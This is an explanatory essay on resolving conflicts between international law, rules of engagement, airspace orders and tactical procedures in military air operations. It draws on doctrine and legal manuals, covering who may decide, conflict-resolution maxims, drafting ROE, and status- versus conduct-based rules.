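# Resolving conflicts between law, rules of engagement and tactical procedures in military operations, and who resolves them

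## The layers of rules and the people who issue them

Armed forces act under several sets of rules at once. International law limits whom and what they may attack. Governments and commanders add rules of engagement (ROE), which are directives on when, where, how and against whom a unit may use force. Operational orders assign missions and airspace, and tactical procedures standardize how crews fly, identify other aircraft, communicate and use weapons. Different people issue each set on different timescales, and a crew in the air has to satisfy all of them.

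In an invented but ordinary case, two fighters are patrolling near a border at night when their radar picks up an aircraft that neither pilot can identify. It is forty miles away and closing, and it does not answer the coded electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The law of armed conflict (the international law governing the use of force in war, also called international humanitarian law) requires the pilots to do everything feasible to verify that the aircraft is a military target before they fire. The rules of engagement (ROE) for this operation allow them to fire only in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, or with permission from headquarters. That day's airspace control order (ACO), which lists the routes and volumes of airspace in force, has no friendly route where the aircraft is flying. The squadron's procedure for an unknown aircraft is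 for one fighter to approach from behind and look at it while the other holds back to provide cover. None of this identifies the aircraft, which could be an enemy, an airliner with a broken radio, or a friendly aircraft whose crew is working from yesterday's order.

Rule 40 of the *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), from the Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research at Harvard University, sets out the duty to verify. It lists information a crew may rely on, including what they can see, replies to radio calls, radar and infrared signatures, identification codes, height, speed and track, and civil flight information. Crews should use the best means available in the circumstances, and they have fewer means when a threat is seconds away than when it is forty miles off.

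### The four layers

States make the law of armed conflict by treaty and by custom. A treaty binds the States that join it. Melzer and Boothby explain in *Law of Air and Missile Warfare* that custom arises when States generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it, and that it binds every party to a conflict. The law of air warfare is mostly custom because States have never agreed a comprehensive treaty on it. In the Harvard manual, a group of experts tried to write down the existing law in 175 rules, which carry the experts' authority but are not binding. The law of armed conflict changes over decades. Some influential States, including the United States, have still not ratified the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty with the main rules on attacks. Individuals who commit serious breaches can be tried for war crimes in national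 or international courts.

A government and its commanders issue ROE, which bind that government's forces. Under the US standing ROE of June 2005, which the US Department of Defense (2023) released in partly censored form, the Secretary of Defense approves the rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them. Commanders lower down may write ROE for their own missions, provided these comply with the law and with their seniors' ROE. A commander who tightens what the Secretary has approved must notify the Secretary as soon as practicable. ROE can change far faster than law. The 2020 US Army handbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* advises military lawyers to expect fluid rules in the first few days of an operation and to look at every new ROE message immediately.

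A breach of ROE is not in itself a breach of international law. According to a Cambridge University Press textbook chapter also titled *Rules of Engagement*, US practice is to prosecute it as a violation of a lawful general order. Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009) note in *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* that ROE are lawful commands in some nations and only guidance in others, so the same shot could lead to a court martial in one air force and a milder response in another.

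Operational orders deal more directly with the day's flying. The standing airspace control plan sets out how a force manages its airspace, and the ACO puts it into effect. The air tasking order (ATO) assigns missions to aircraft, with accompanying special instructions (SPINS). These orders bind everyone who flies in the operation. Headquarters reissues them regularly, and controllers with delegated authority can adjust airspace before a formal change is published. A crew that disregards them has disobeyed an order, but it may face a more immediate danger from its own side's air defences. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024), keeping to the published airspace measures can serve as a means of identification, so a crew that strays from its route begins to look like an enemy.

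Tactical procedures come from air forces and alliances, which publish them in manuals, and from the squadrons that train to them. Crews must follow them, usually with some room for judgement in an emergency. Revising them tends to take months or years, and allies can agree on a procedure before all their forces have the equipment for it. NATO's current airspace doctrine, issued in March 2024, made Mode 5, a mode of electronic identification, a standard for entering a theatre of operations, but Denmark recorded that not all of its aircraft, ships and radars had it yet. A crew that departs from a procedure normally faces a safety inquiry or retraining, unless it also broke an order or the law.

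### Three principles of the law of armed conflict

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants, at military objectives, and at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. An enemy bomber is a military objective by its nature, while an airliner is a civilian object. Under the Harvard University manual, an airliner keeps its protection even if it strays into a no-fly zone. If in doubt, attackers must presume that it is not helping the enemy's military action. An airliner can lose its protection, for instance by carrying troops, but attacking it is still unlawful if the attackers could divert it for inspection or control it in some other way. An appropriate level of command should decide whether to attack an airliner.

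Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. If the enemy parks a fuel lorry beside a full apartment block, the lorry is a lawful target, but bombing it would be unlawful if the bomb would probably kill dozens of residents. If the target were instead a missile launcher minutes from firing on a city, the attack might be lawful. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on the actual outcome. Grant, Richard and colleagues (2020), in *The Law of Air, Space, and Cyber Operations*, a manual for US Air Force lawyers, warn against confusing this with proportionality in self-defence, which limits force to what is needed to respond decisively to a threat.

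Precautions in attack are the steps that put the other two principles into practice: verifying the target, choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians, and calling off the attack if the facts change. If planners can cut a railway equally well at a bridge in a town or at one in open country, they must choose the one in open country. The law requires only what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The duty falls on everyone who plans, orders or carries out an attack, so a pilot who sees that the target is a school bus must break off the attack, whatever the planners believed. The same duty applies to operations with uncrewed aircraft.

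US manuals instead list five principles (military necessity, humanity, distinction, proportionality and honour) and cover precautions separately. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are the parts of the law that most directly determine what a crew must or must not do.

### How the layers fit inside one another

Rules of engagement (ROE) are usually pictured using two Venn diagrams that Captain Ashley Roach of the US Navy drew in 1983, both described in Phillips's *Rules of Engagement* (1993). In the first, ROE form a small circle inside the larger circle of actions that the law permits. In the second, ROE are the area where law, operations, diplomacy and policy overlap. Phillips, a Canadian military lawyer, drops diplomacy as a separate category, arguing that a diplomatic constraint is always either a political aim or an international legal obligation. On this view, ROE should permit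 only actions that are consistent with law, national policy and military need.

Policy can make ROE more restrictive than the law. In the 1986 American raid on Libya, the ROE allowed each aircraft only one pass over its target because political leaders did not want aircrew captured, although the law of armed conflict does not forbid a second pass. Cole and colleagues point out that some nations also limit civilian harm to a level below what the law would accept.

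ROE can be narrower than the law in this way, but they can never permit what the law forbids. Grant and colleagues add that the absence of a rule of engagement does not excuse breaking the law either. A pilot who shoots down an airliner that is still legally protected cannot use as a defense that the ROE allowed it or did not prohibit it.

How much more restrictive than the law ROE should be is disputed. Phillips reports wide agreement among writers on the subject that ROE should be no tighter than the law requires unless there is a very clear reason. The Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* argues that "minimum force" rules suit peacekeeping, but that in a large war they hold commanders to standards the law does not impose and put the mission at risk. But restraint can serve a political purpose. Before the fighting over the Falkland Islands, the British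 admiral Sandy Woodward feared that London, wanting to appear the wronged party, would issue an instruction to let the enemy fire first. Phillips thinks Woodward was right to insist on a legal right to fire first, but that the government was entitled to restrict it. That seems correct, and it means that complaints about tight ROE are usually about policy.

Countries have joined different treaties and interpret the same ones differently, which the diagrams don't show because they use a single circle for the law. A coalition rule can therefore be lawful for one member but permit some actions that are unlawful for another.

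Orders and procedures must comply with both the law and the ROE. A squadron may require two independent signs of identity where the ROE require one, but if the ROE require a hostile act before pilots fire, it may not teach them to fire on any aircraft that fails to answer the electronic query. NATO's definition excludes tactical instructions from ROE, which in principle separates the two clearly, but political leaders have sometimes ignored the separation. Phillips treats the American air strike of December 1983 on Syrian positions in Lebanon, for which Washington set targets, weapons and timing, as a warning of what happens when they do. The documents also mix the layers. SPINS usually reprint parts of the ROE, and an ACO may restrict when crews can arm their weapons, so a document's title does not reliably show which layer a given sentence belongs to.

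### Who may decide what

The offices below come from NATO doctrine and from the US system that Grant and colleagues describe. A component is the land, sea, air or special-operations part of a joint force.

| Office | May decide | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Political leadership | Approves ROE; may reserve certain weapons or targets for its own consent | Cannot permit what the law forbids |
| Joint force commander | Commands the whole operation; approves the airspace control plan; sets the acceptable risk | Cannot widen ROE beyond what higher authority has approved |
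| Air commander | Plans and tasks air missions; issues SPINS | May tighten ROE but not loosen them |
| Airspace control authority | Writes the airspace control plan; issues the ACO | Cannot approve or refuse a component's operations |
| Area air defence commander (in NATO, the air and missile defence commander) | Sets weapons-control and identification procedures for air defence | Works within the ROE |
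| Air operations centre | Produces the daily orders and changes them as events require | Acts on the air commander's authority |
| Legal adviser | Reviews plans, targets and draft ROE; interprets the rules for staff on duty | Advises; the commander decides |
| Airborne controller | Directs aircraft from a radar aircraft; adjusts airspace and identifies contacts where superiors have delegated this | Can relay a permission but not invent one |
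| Flight lead | Leads the formation; judges whether the facts meet the conditions for firing; breaks off an attack | Cannot waive an identification requirement |

The officer who serves as airspace control authority divides up the airspace but does not have the final say over its use. If an army commander wants to fire rockets through a busy air corridor and the two cannot agree, the dispute goes to the joint force commander. NATO normally gives air command, airspace control and air defence to one person, who can then resolve conflicts between keeping corridors safe and leaving air defences free to fire. But this arrangement also gives the airspace control authority a stake in any dispute with the army or navy, which is a good reason to refer such disputes to the joint force commander.

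Lawyers work in the planning and current-operations sections of an air operations centre. They can object to a plan, propose an amendment, or recommend that the commander ask for wider authority. The Army's *Rules of Engagement* chapter states that commanders remain responsible for the ROE.

Self-defence is the main exception to the need for decisions from higher command. Under the US standing rules, a unit commander always has the right and duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and people at any level may judge that an attack is imminent from the facts they know at the time. If the stranger in the opening case turned towards the patrol and locked a missile radar onto it, an American flight lead could treat that as hostile intent and fire without asking headquarters.

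Some other countries have no standing ROE, and some keep self-defence outside ROE altogether. The American and NATO rules are the best documented, though the United States withheld parts of its standing ROE when it released the rest. Coalition crews may have to work under two systems at once. In the months before the 1991 Gulf War, Canadian CF-18s flew patrols over the Persian Gulf on the American schedule. According to Phillips, Canada kept authority over how its aircraft took part in the campaign, while American commanders controlled each mission through the ATO and radar aircraft or cruisers. The pilots' immediate concern was knowing when they could fire to protect themselves or others without starting the war.

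## Recognising a conflict and deciding which rule prevails

Rules conflict when a person or system cannot comply with every rule that applies. Two documents can look inconsistent without conflicting in this sense, and a crew that mistakes an ordinary restriction for a conflict may choose between rules when it could have obeyed both.

*Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), by the United Nations' International Law Commission, distinguishes two relationships between rules of international law. Sometimes one rule helps to interpret another, and both apply together. In a true conflict, both rules cover the facts and bind the people involved but lead to incompatible decisions, so someone has to choose between them.

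The Commission was concerned with fields such as trade, environmental and human rights law, not military orders, so its conclusions apply only partly here. Neither treaties nor customary law outranks the other, and the Commission warned against treating international law as a hierarchy like a domestic legal system. International lawyers can therefore seldom settle a conflict by asking which rule ranks higher, but military lawyers usually can, because a chain of command is a hierarchy.

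### Finding out whether there is a conflict

A commander, lawyer or crew member can work through five questions in this order:

1. Do people disagree about the facts or about the rules?
2. Does one rule require what another forbids, or does it only permit it?
3. Is either rule out of date, missing something, or issued without authority?
4. Is there a reasonable reading under which the crew can comply with both?
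5. If not, which rule prevails, and who may decide?

Suppose a controller believes an unidentified aircraft is an airliner, while the flight lead believes it is a bomber. They agree on the rule, so ranking rules will not help them. They need a radio call, a closer look, or a decision from whoever the ROE make responsible for identification. Some disputes are less clear-cut because they concern what a rule means. Under the US definition in the Army's *Rules of Engagement* chapter, hostile intent includes a threat to use force to impede the mission, and an imminent threat need not be immediate. Two officers could agree on an aircraft's track, speed and radar emissions and still disagree about whether these amount to hostile intent. A legal adviser can help with that, but only one rule is involved, so there is still no conflict between rules.

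Most confusion arises when one rule permits what another forbids. Suppose the law of armed conflict permits an attack on an enemy radar station, but the ROE forbid attacks within five miles of a particular dam, and the radar is two miles from it. A crew that leaves the radar alone complies with both, because the law does not require the attack. A commander who wants to attack the radar would need to ask for wider ROE. If a badly drafted ROE message seems to permit an illegal attack, holding fire complies with both the law and the ROE, but someone should correct the message before a crew relies on it.

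An order to bomb a working hospital that the enemy is not using for military purposes creates a real conflict, because the crew cannot obey both the order and the law. The law prevails, so the crew must refuse. However, US military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

Operational orders can also conflict with each other. An air tasking order may assign a tanker to a refuelling track at 0200 while the airspace control order closes the only route that would get it there on time from its planned take-off. If the tanker can take off twenty minutes earlier and has enough fuel to fly around the closure, it can comply with both orders. Whether two orders are compatible may therefore depend on fuel and timing as much as on their wording.

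Checking whether a rule is valid comes after comparing the texts, which is quicker, because the validity check can require a call to headquarters. The Department of Defense's *Manual for Courts-Martial*, in its 2015 text, treats a general order as unlawful if it contradicts the Constitution, US law or lawful superior orders, or otherwise exceeds the issuer's authority. This check resolves many apparent conflicts. For example, a wing commander's general order that contradicts a lawful order from the air commander has no force, so the air commander's order applies. The manual also notes that regulations offering only general guidelines may not be enforceable as orders, so advice in a tactics manual does not compete with an instruction in the SPINS.

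An old order may still be in force. A general order remains in effect after the commander who issued it leaves, until it expires or someone rescinds it. Not having seen a general order is no defence, but for other lawful orders prosecutors must prove that the accused actually knew of the order. A crew flying on yesterday's airspace control order needs today's, because the old one has expired.

A missing rule calls for a different remedy. When a specialised body of law does not cover a matter, the Commission applies the general law. The American system fills gaps in ROE in a similar way. According to the Army's chapter, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, and reasonable force, to accomplish their mission unless a restriction is in force. An ally whose ROE list what is permitted would treat the same gap as a prohibition. If a coalition has no rule for something such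 as a drifting surveillance balloon, one crew may shoot it down while another believes it has no authority to. The staff should ask for a rule before that happens.

Two valid rules that seem to conflict may still be compatible on a reasonable reading. Under what the Commission calls harmonisation, lawyers should interpret several rules on one issue, as far as possible, as a single set of compatible obligations. Ney (2020), then the Department of Defense's General Counsel, applies a similar idea to military orders in a memorandum on the law of war. Service members should not take an order as implicitly authorising a violation if another interpretation is reasonably available, and when appropriate they should ask questions through proper channels. For example, an order to clear a corridor by 0300 means diverting the traffic in it, not shooting down airliners. But the interpretation has to be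 one the commander could have meant. A crew cannot interpret an order not to cross a line as permission to cross it briefly.

### The higher, the more specific and the later rule

When two valid rules remain incompatible, lawyers apply three maxims. The higher rule prevails over the lower (*lex superior*), the more specific over the more general (*lex specialis*), and the later over the earlier (*lex posterior*). In a military hierarchy, a rule's rank comes first, and specificity and date matter mainly between rules from the same authority.

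Only a few rules of international law outrank the rest. Peremptory norms, also called *jus cogens*, are rules from which States may never depart. The International Law Commission's examples include the bans on genocide and torture and the basic rules of the law of armed conflict. Under Article 103 of the United Nations Charter, a member State's obligations under the Charter, including those created by binding Security Council decisions, prevail over its obligations under other treaties. For example, if the Council imposes a binding flight ban, a member State cannot rely on an air transport treaty to keep flying.

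A rule that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, but one that conflicts with the Charter is inapplicable only to the extent of the conflict. A faulty military order is usually better treated in the second way. If one line of an ATO exceeds the ROE, crews should disregard that line and fly the rest.

A permission from a higher level does not override a prohibition from a lower one, so the maxim that the higher rule prevails can mislead when applied to military rules. The American system depends on lower-level prohibitions remaining in force. Commanders adapt the standing ROE through supplemental measures, which are optional rules for a particular mission. According to the Army's chapter, the measures reserved to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the most senior operational commanders are generally permissive, meaning they allow a weapon or tactic that is otherwise restricted.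 The measures left to subordinate commanders are all restrictive. Any level may therefore add restrictions, and the crew must obey all that apply.

The case for preferring a specific rule is that it takes better account of the circumstances and often shows more clearly what its drafters wanted. The general rule still helps to interpret it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which the Commission cites, the International Court of Justice held that the human rights ban on arbitrary killing continues in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. A specific rule cannot override a peremptory norm, and it may also have to give way if it would frustrate the purpose of the general rule or harm third parties, who in war include civilians. For example, two commanders cannot agree on a special arrangement for one valley that gives civilians there less protection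 than the law does.

Suppose the ROE allow fighters to fire only in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The air commander later issues SPINS that allow crews to fire on any aircraft in a certain corridor that fails to return a valid identification code. These SPINS are invalid, even though they are later and more specific than the ROE, because the air commander may tighten the ROE but not loosen them. A crew in the corridor might well follow them by mistake. If the SPINS had instead forbidden missile shots in the corridor without visual identification, they would have prevailed.

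A specific permission prevails over a general prohibition when the same commander issued both and evidently intended an exception. For example, if one order keeps all aircraft above 10,000 feet and another allows rescue helicopters to fly at 500 feet in an eastern sector, the helicopters may fly at 500 feet there.

The later-rule maxim is limited in a similar way. Article 30 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives priority to the later of two treaties on the same subject when all the parties to the later one also joined the earlier. The presumption in favour of the later treaty is strongest when both treaties belong to the same field and serve similar aims. If a State makes incompatible promises to different partners, both promises bind it, and it may be held responsible for breaking one. The Commission found no general rule for deciding which one to break. If a government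 has promised overflight to an ally and closed airspace to a neighbour, for example, its pilots cannot resolve the conflict by comparing dates. Dates are more useful within a single chain of command. Today's ACO replaces yesterday's, and new ROE from the Secretary of Defense replace the old ones, but a later squadron order replaces neither the ACO nor the ROE.

The two maxims conflict when the more specific rule is also the earlier one. Suppose a commander forbids flights below 5,000 feet over a hospital on Monday, then opens the whole sector to low flying on Thursday. The Commission declines to rank the maxims and leaves the choice to context, which here means finding out what the commander intended. Until they know, crews can comply with both orders by staying above 5,000 feet over the hospital, since Thursday's order permits low flying without requiring it.

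### Four hard cases

A fighter crew may receive conflicting orders from two controllers of the same rank, first to stay south of a river and then to go north of it to inspect an unknown aircraft. The controllers may not have equal authority on this subject, since one may have authority over airspace and the other over air defence. If their authority is equal, the procedure in the Government of Canada's *QR&O*, the regulations that govern its armed forces, is for the person who receives the orders to point out the conflict to the superior who gave the later one, and to obey that order if the superior insists. The 1990 US Navy Regulations, which also apply to the US Marine Corps, have a similar rule for enlisted personnel and add a duty to report to the first superior as soon as practicable.

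This spares the junior person from judging between two seniors and leaves the choice with an officer who knows about the conflict, but it favours whoever speaks last. Two stubborn controllers could send the same crew back and forth across the river, so they need a common superior to decide. Under the U.S. Navy's *Statutory Authority for United States Navy Regulations*, a headquarters that wants to impose administrative requirements on commands outside its own chain needs the agreement of those commands' first common superior. By analogy, a dispute between air controllers would go to the air operations centre.

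Under the US rules, supplemental measures may restrict force used to accomplish a mission but not force used in unit self-defence, a distinction set out in the Army's chapter. Suppose the SPINS forbid any use of weapons within ten miles of a tense border, and an enemy fighter attacks an American patrol inside that strip. The ban seems to conflict with the US rules because they make unit self-defence an obligation as well as a right. If it were only a right, the crew could comply with both by not firing. Because of the distinction, the ban prevents the patrol from attacking targets in the strip but not from defending itself. According to the chapter, the line between the two kinds of force is not always clear, and a patrol that chases an attacker after it has turned for home may no longer be acting in self-defence.

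Individuals have less protection from such limits than units do. A unit commander may restrict self-defence by members of the unit, for example by ordering a wingman to hold fire while friendly aircraft pass in front. Only the President or the Secretary of Defense may authorise US forces to defend foreign forces, so an American crew that sees an allied aircraft under attack in the strip must already have that authority to defend it. If US and coalition rules on self-defence appear inconsistent, American forces refer the question up their own chain of command and follow US ROE until they have an answer.

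In the third case, a safety procedure requires an aircraft that loses radio contact to turn left and climb to stay clear of other traffic, but on tonight's patrol a left turn would take it into a neutral country, which the ROE forbid it to enter. The ROE rank higher than the procedure, and the neutral country's sovereignty is a further reason to follow them, so the crew should look for another way to stay clear of traffic, such as turning right or changing altitude. Planners can foresee this conflict by plotting the procedure on a map, and they should publish a right-turn version for that patrol before take-off.

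The answer may change if staying on the permitted side would probably kill the crew. The Commission's separate 2001 articles on State responsibility recognise distress as an excuse when there is no other reasonable way to save lives, unless the act is likely to create a comparable or greater danger. The excuse is stronger for a damaged aircraft gliding towards the nearest runway than for an armed formation crossing a border where both sides expect an attack. Planners can seldom rely on it for an uncrewed aircraft, which has nobody on board to save.

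In the last case, a general duty conflicts with a specific time limit. Headquarters orders a strike no later than 0215, and at 0214 the crew has not finished verifying the target. The order is later and more specific than the legal duty to take precautions, but it cannot override that duty, which comes from a higher layer. The two may still be compatible, because the time available affects which precautions are feasible. If the target is a missile launcher that will fire on a city at 0216, a further ten-minute check is not feasible. If headquarters chose 0215 to suit the tanker schedule, it can probably change the schedule, which would make the check feasible. The reason for the deadline therefore matters more than the deadline itself, and is hard to represent in software that only ranks rules.

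US guidance now addresses this tension. The Lieber Institute's *2023 Law of War Manual Revision* (2023) reports that the Department of Defense added a section on feasible precautions to verify that targets are military objectives. According to the news site The Debrief, which quotes the update, it confirms that the law does not prevent decisive action when time is short, and that personnel may act on "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time". A crew under pressure may therefore act on incomplete information, but it still has to make an assessment. If the information at 0215 does not support a good-faith judgement that the target is military, the crew must not attack, and the commander who set the deadline has to decide whether to extend it.

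### Which rule prevails and who may decide

| Type of conflict | Rule that prevails | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Permission against prohibition from a different level (apparent conflict) | The prohibition | The crew complies; the authority behind the prohibition may lift it, if it is not a rule of law |
| Order against law | The law | Nobody may waive the law; everyone involved must refuse |
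| Lower order wider than the ROE | The ROE | Only an authority entitled to widen the ROE |
| Lower order narrower than the ROE | The lower order | The commander who issued it, or a superior |
| Two orders from one commander | The later or more specific; if these differ, what the commander intended | That commander |
| Two orders from equals | The later, if its issuer insists after learning of the conflict | The first common superior |
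| Local restriction against unit self-defence (US rules) | Unit self-defence | The unit commander; coalition inconsistencies go up the US chain |
| Safety procedure against a border ban | The ban, except in genuine distress | The authority that set the ban; the aircraft's commander if lives are at immediate risk |
| Precautions against a deadline | The duty to take feasible precautions | The commander who set the deadline may extend it; the crew may break off |

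## Writing rules of engagement, agreeing them with allies and changing them

Staffs can prevent many conflicts between rules while drafting them, before anyone needs an urgent answer. *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a US Army manual with a chapter on ROE, explains that the wording needs care because ROE have to convey national policy to commanders who may be unable to reach anyone senior. The Department of Defense sets out a drafting process in its standing ROE. The Sanremo handbook, which Cole and colleagues published in November 2009 and which is now available in nine languages, offers a process that any country can use. The later *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, from the US Naval War College's law journal, has the same purpose.

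### From a mandate to a pocket card

Suppose the United Nations Security Council authorises a coalition to protect relief flights into a besieged region, and bans all other military flights there. The coalition needs a rule on what a fighter crew may do about an aircraft that breaks the ban.

In the American process, the staff first review the standing ROE, any rules already in force for the region or the mission, the Security Council resolution, international law, the host country's law and their allies' ROE. Lawyers must also say whether an armed conflict exists and, if so, whether it is between States, because the answer affects whom the coalition may attack. In this example the coalition is not at war with anyone, so its crews may enforce the ban but may not attack the local air force on sight.

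Policy narrows the rule further. The participating governments do not want to start a war over a stray transport aircraft, so they insist on a warning first and want a senior officer to decide whether to fire.

Operations officers then write a draft, with a lawyer as their main assistant. The Department of Defense and Cole and colleagues both put operators in charge of drafting because ROE have to support the plan. The Sanremo handbook gives them a menu of numbered rules, with blanks for details such as range, weapon or nationality. A draft might read: "Crews may use force, including deadly force, against military aircraft that break the ban inside the protected area, after a warning. The air commander retains this rule." Retaining a rule means that nobody may use it until the named commander agrees, case by case or for a set period, area or mission.

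American staffs test draft ROE in the same war games they use to compare plans. They look for permissions that a higher headquarters normally keeps but a subordinate would need, and they consider what would happen to the plan if the request for them failed. In this case the staff might find that a jet can cross the protected area in five minutes, but reaching the air commander takes eight. They could ask the air commander to delegate the decision to the duty officer in the air operations centre. They could also start the warnings further out, or accept that some intruders will get through.

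The lawyer reviews the draft and notices that "military aircraft" includes military medical aircraft, which have special protection, so the staff add an exception. The lawyer should also read the rest of the operation order because, as Cole and colleagues warn, guidance on force often appears in several parts of an order, and drafters have to make them agree.

Each government then approves the rule for its own forces. In the American system, the number of a supplemental measure shows who can approve it. The Secretary of Defense approves measures 001 to 099, and the combatant commanders, who each run US operations in a region or a field such as transport, approve measures 100 to 199. Subordinate commanders may use measures from 200 up unless a superior has withheld them. Most of the measures are still secret, but in one sample message a task force commander requests measure 110, the authority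 to use riot control agents such as pepper spray, because of crime around the force's bases.

The air commander's control over the rule applies only to enforcing the ban and does not affect an American patrol's right of self-defence. In *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, Corn calls for recalibrating the standing rules on force and questions how far they should rest on self-defence rather than on the public authority a State gives its forces.

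An American wing commander worried about mistakes might add a requirement to identify the intruder by eye. The Secretary of Defense must be notified of this through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or, if time is short, at the same time as the Chairman. Otherwise, the Secretary could believe that crews still had an authority that a subordinate had taken away.

The approved rule reaches crews through the special instructions, briefings and pocket cards. A card for this operation might carry four lines:

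- You may use force to defend yourself, your formation and the relief flights.
- Warn first if there is time.
- Do not fire on an aircraft only because it has broken the ban, unless the air operations centre passes you the air commander's permission.
- That permission never covers medical aircraft.

The first line assumes that American crews already have authority to defend foreign relief flights. According to Cole and colleagues, a card cannot replace training, and it must not authorise more force than the holder's national law allows.

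Secrecy makes rules of engagement (ROE) harder to teach. The Department of Defense wants ROE classified at the lowest possible level so that they reach more of the force. In its messages, a measure's number and its meaning are each unclassified on their own but confidential when they appear together. The Sanremo drafters found that officers often arrived at international courses knowing only their own national rules, which they could not show to one another.

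### Status or conduct

Rules that allow force against people are based on either status or conduct (Carswell, 2014, *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations*). A status-based rule allows an attack because of what the target is, for example a member of the enemy's armed forces, and applies only in armed conflict. A conduct-based rule allows force in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and can apply at any time from peace to war.

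Under a status-based rule, US forces may engage a force without waiting for a hostile act once a competent authority has declared that force hostile. The Department of Defense withheld the passage on who may make that declaration.

The choice can determine whether a fighter crew may attack. For example, a crew may have identified a bomber from a neighbouring country's air force flying home with empty bomb racks. They may attack it if their government has declared that air force hostile, but not under a conduct-based rule, because the bomber is neither attacking nor threatening to attack.

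Status-based rules let a force take the initiative. In a war between air forces, a side that had to wait for hostile conduct might lose aircraft to missiles fired from beyond visual range. Crews under status-based rules also don't have to guess at intentions. But the decision then depends entirely on identification, and a crew that misidentifies a target may kill people who have done nothing threatening.

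Conduct-based rules are safer where civilian, neutral and hostile aircraft fly in the same airspace, or where governments want to avoid starting a war. But they let the other side act first, and crews must interpret behaviour under pressure, such as whether a turn towards a patrol is an attack or a navigation error. Carswell adds that forces usually classify their definition of an imminent threat, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it matches the law.

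Most wartime ROE contain both conduct-based and status-based rules. The Sanremo model card for armed conflict states that soldiers may defend themselves at all times, then leaves a space for listing the enemy forces and objects they may attack. In the relief operation, a conduct-based rule for self-defence and a retained rule for enforcing the ban would be enough. A status-based rule would make sense only if the coalition were in an armed conflict with the local air force.

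### Why treaty language makes poor orders

Carswell, a former military lawyer, wrote in a personal capacity while serving as the delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to the US and Canadian armed forces. He argues that soldiers in combat act largely out of conformity with their unit and obedience to their superiors, so a direct order will outweigh a half-remembered lecture on the Geneva Conventions. He concludes that the law has to be part of the orders, manuals and training that soldiers already follow. In his view, an artillery manual that builds distinction and proportionality into its ordinary instructions will do more good than one that reprints the treaties.

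Treaties are not written as instructions to soldiers. Under the First Additional Protocol, civilians have protection from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A soldier needs to know whether a man storing bombs in a garage is taking a direct part. Which treaty rules apply also depends on how lawyers classify the fighting, and a soldier cannot be expected to work that out at a checkpoint. ROE use other terms, such as "declared hostile force", which the drafters have to match to the legal categories. Carswell describes ICRC staff quoting treaties to military lawyers who treat those treaties as background and work from the ROE.

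A minimum altitude is easy for a pilot to follow, but setting one requires a legal judgement about how much risk aircrew must accept to meet the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. That judgement was contested in NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo and Serbia, when NATO flew many sorties above the reach of Serbian missiles. Commanders had to consider the lives of aircrew, the cost of aircraft and the political effects of losing one, and precision weapons mostly did not need a pilot to see the target. Critics asked whether flying lower would have protected civilians better. Altitude did affect visual identification in some cases, including an attack on a refugee convoy that NATO mistook for a military one. Carswell thinks neither side had an irrefutable case.

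The hardest term to translate is membership of an armed group that has no uniforms or formal enlistment. The ICRC's 2009 guidance proposed a test called continuous combat function. Under the test, someone who fights for the group on a lasting basis is a member, and forces may attack them at any time, even when they are unarmed. A farmer who plants one bomb on his own initiative remains a civilian, and forces may attack him only while he is preparing, carrying out or returning from that act.

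Some military lawyers say the test is too complicated for soldiers and puts them in danger. Michael Schmitt, an American legal scholar, objects that it treats armies and armed groups unequally, since an enemy may attack an army's cook at any time but a group's cook only if he takes a direct part in the fighting. By contrast, Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, thought the test allowed too much killing, because the treaty removes protection only "for such time as" a civilian takes part.

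Carswell replies that soldiers facing an imminent threat can always defend themselves, so they need the membership test only when they plan to attack someone who is not threatening them. A targeting board normally has time to discuss such cases. He says an army's cook is also a trained rifleman, while a civilian contractor who cooks for the army keeps his protection. He answers Alston that lasting members of a fighting force are not civilians.

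The reply about time is convincing for planned strikes, but less so when an aircraft on patrol finds a possible target that it may lose within minutes. Carswell accepts that forces may have to face the danger of detaining a civilian whom they could have killed from a safe distance. An aircrew cannot detain anyone, so in practice it would have to let the person go or call for troops.

Under the ICRC's most disputed recommendation, force against a lawful target must not exceed what is actually necessary in the circumstances. Carswell gives the example of an unarmed child who sits outside a base and telephones bombers whenever a convoy leaves. He argues that if soldiers could safely detain the child, no sensible commander would order them to shoot. Critics accept that restraint may be wise in such a case but deny that the law requires it. Carswell leaves open whether the recommendation will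 become a binding rule. Drafters can avoid the dispute by writing the restraint into the ROE as policy, which binds the force whether or not the law requires it.

### Better drafting or better training

In *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces*, Martins (1994), a US Army lawyer, argues that armies rely too much on drafting rules, and he describes two opposite failures. In Beirut in October 1983, Marine sentries with contradictory ROE hesitated as a truck bomb approached, and it killed 241 marines and sailors. In Somalia in 1993, an American soldier killed an unarmed civilian who was running away, and later said he had been firing a warning shot. A court-martial sentenced him for negligent homicide, but its panel also found that leaders had not stated the ROE clearly and had been negligent in using warning shots to stop fleeing people.

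Martins blames what he calls the legislative model, in which headquarters write ROE like statutes, soldiers interpret them and courts punish mistakes. He argues that people under fire don't stop to interpret texts; they follow whatever principles repeated or powerful experiences have fixed in their minds, so ROE have to shape soldiers' behavior mostly through what they learn before the shooting starts.

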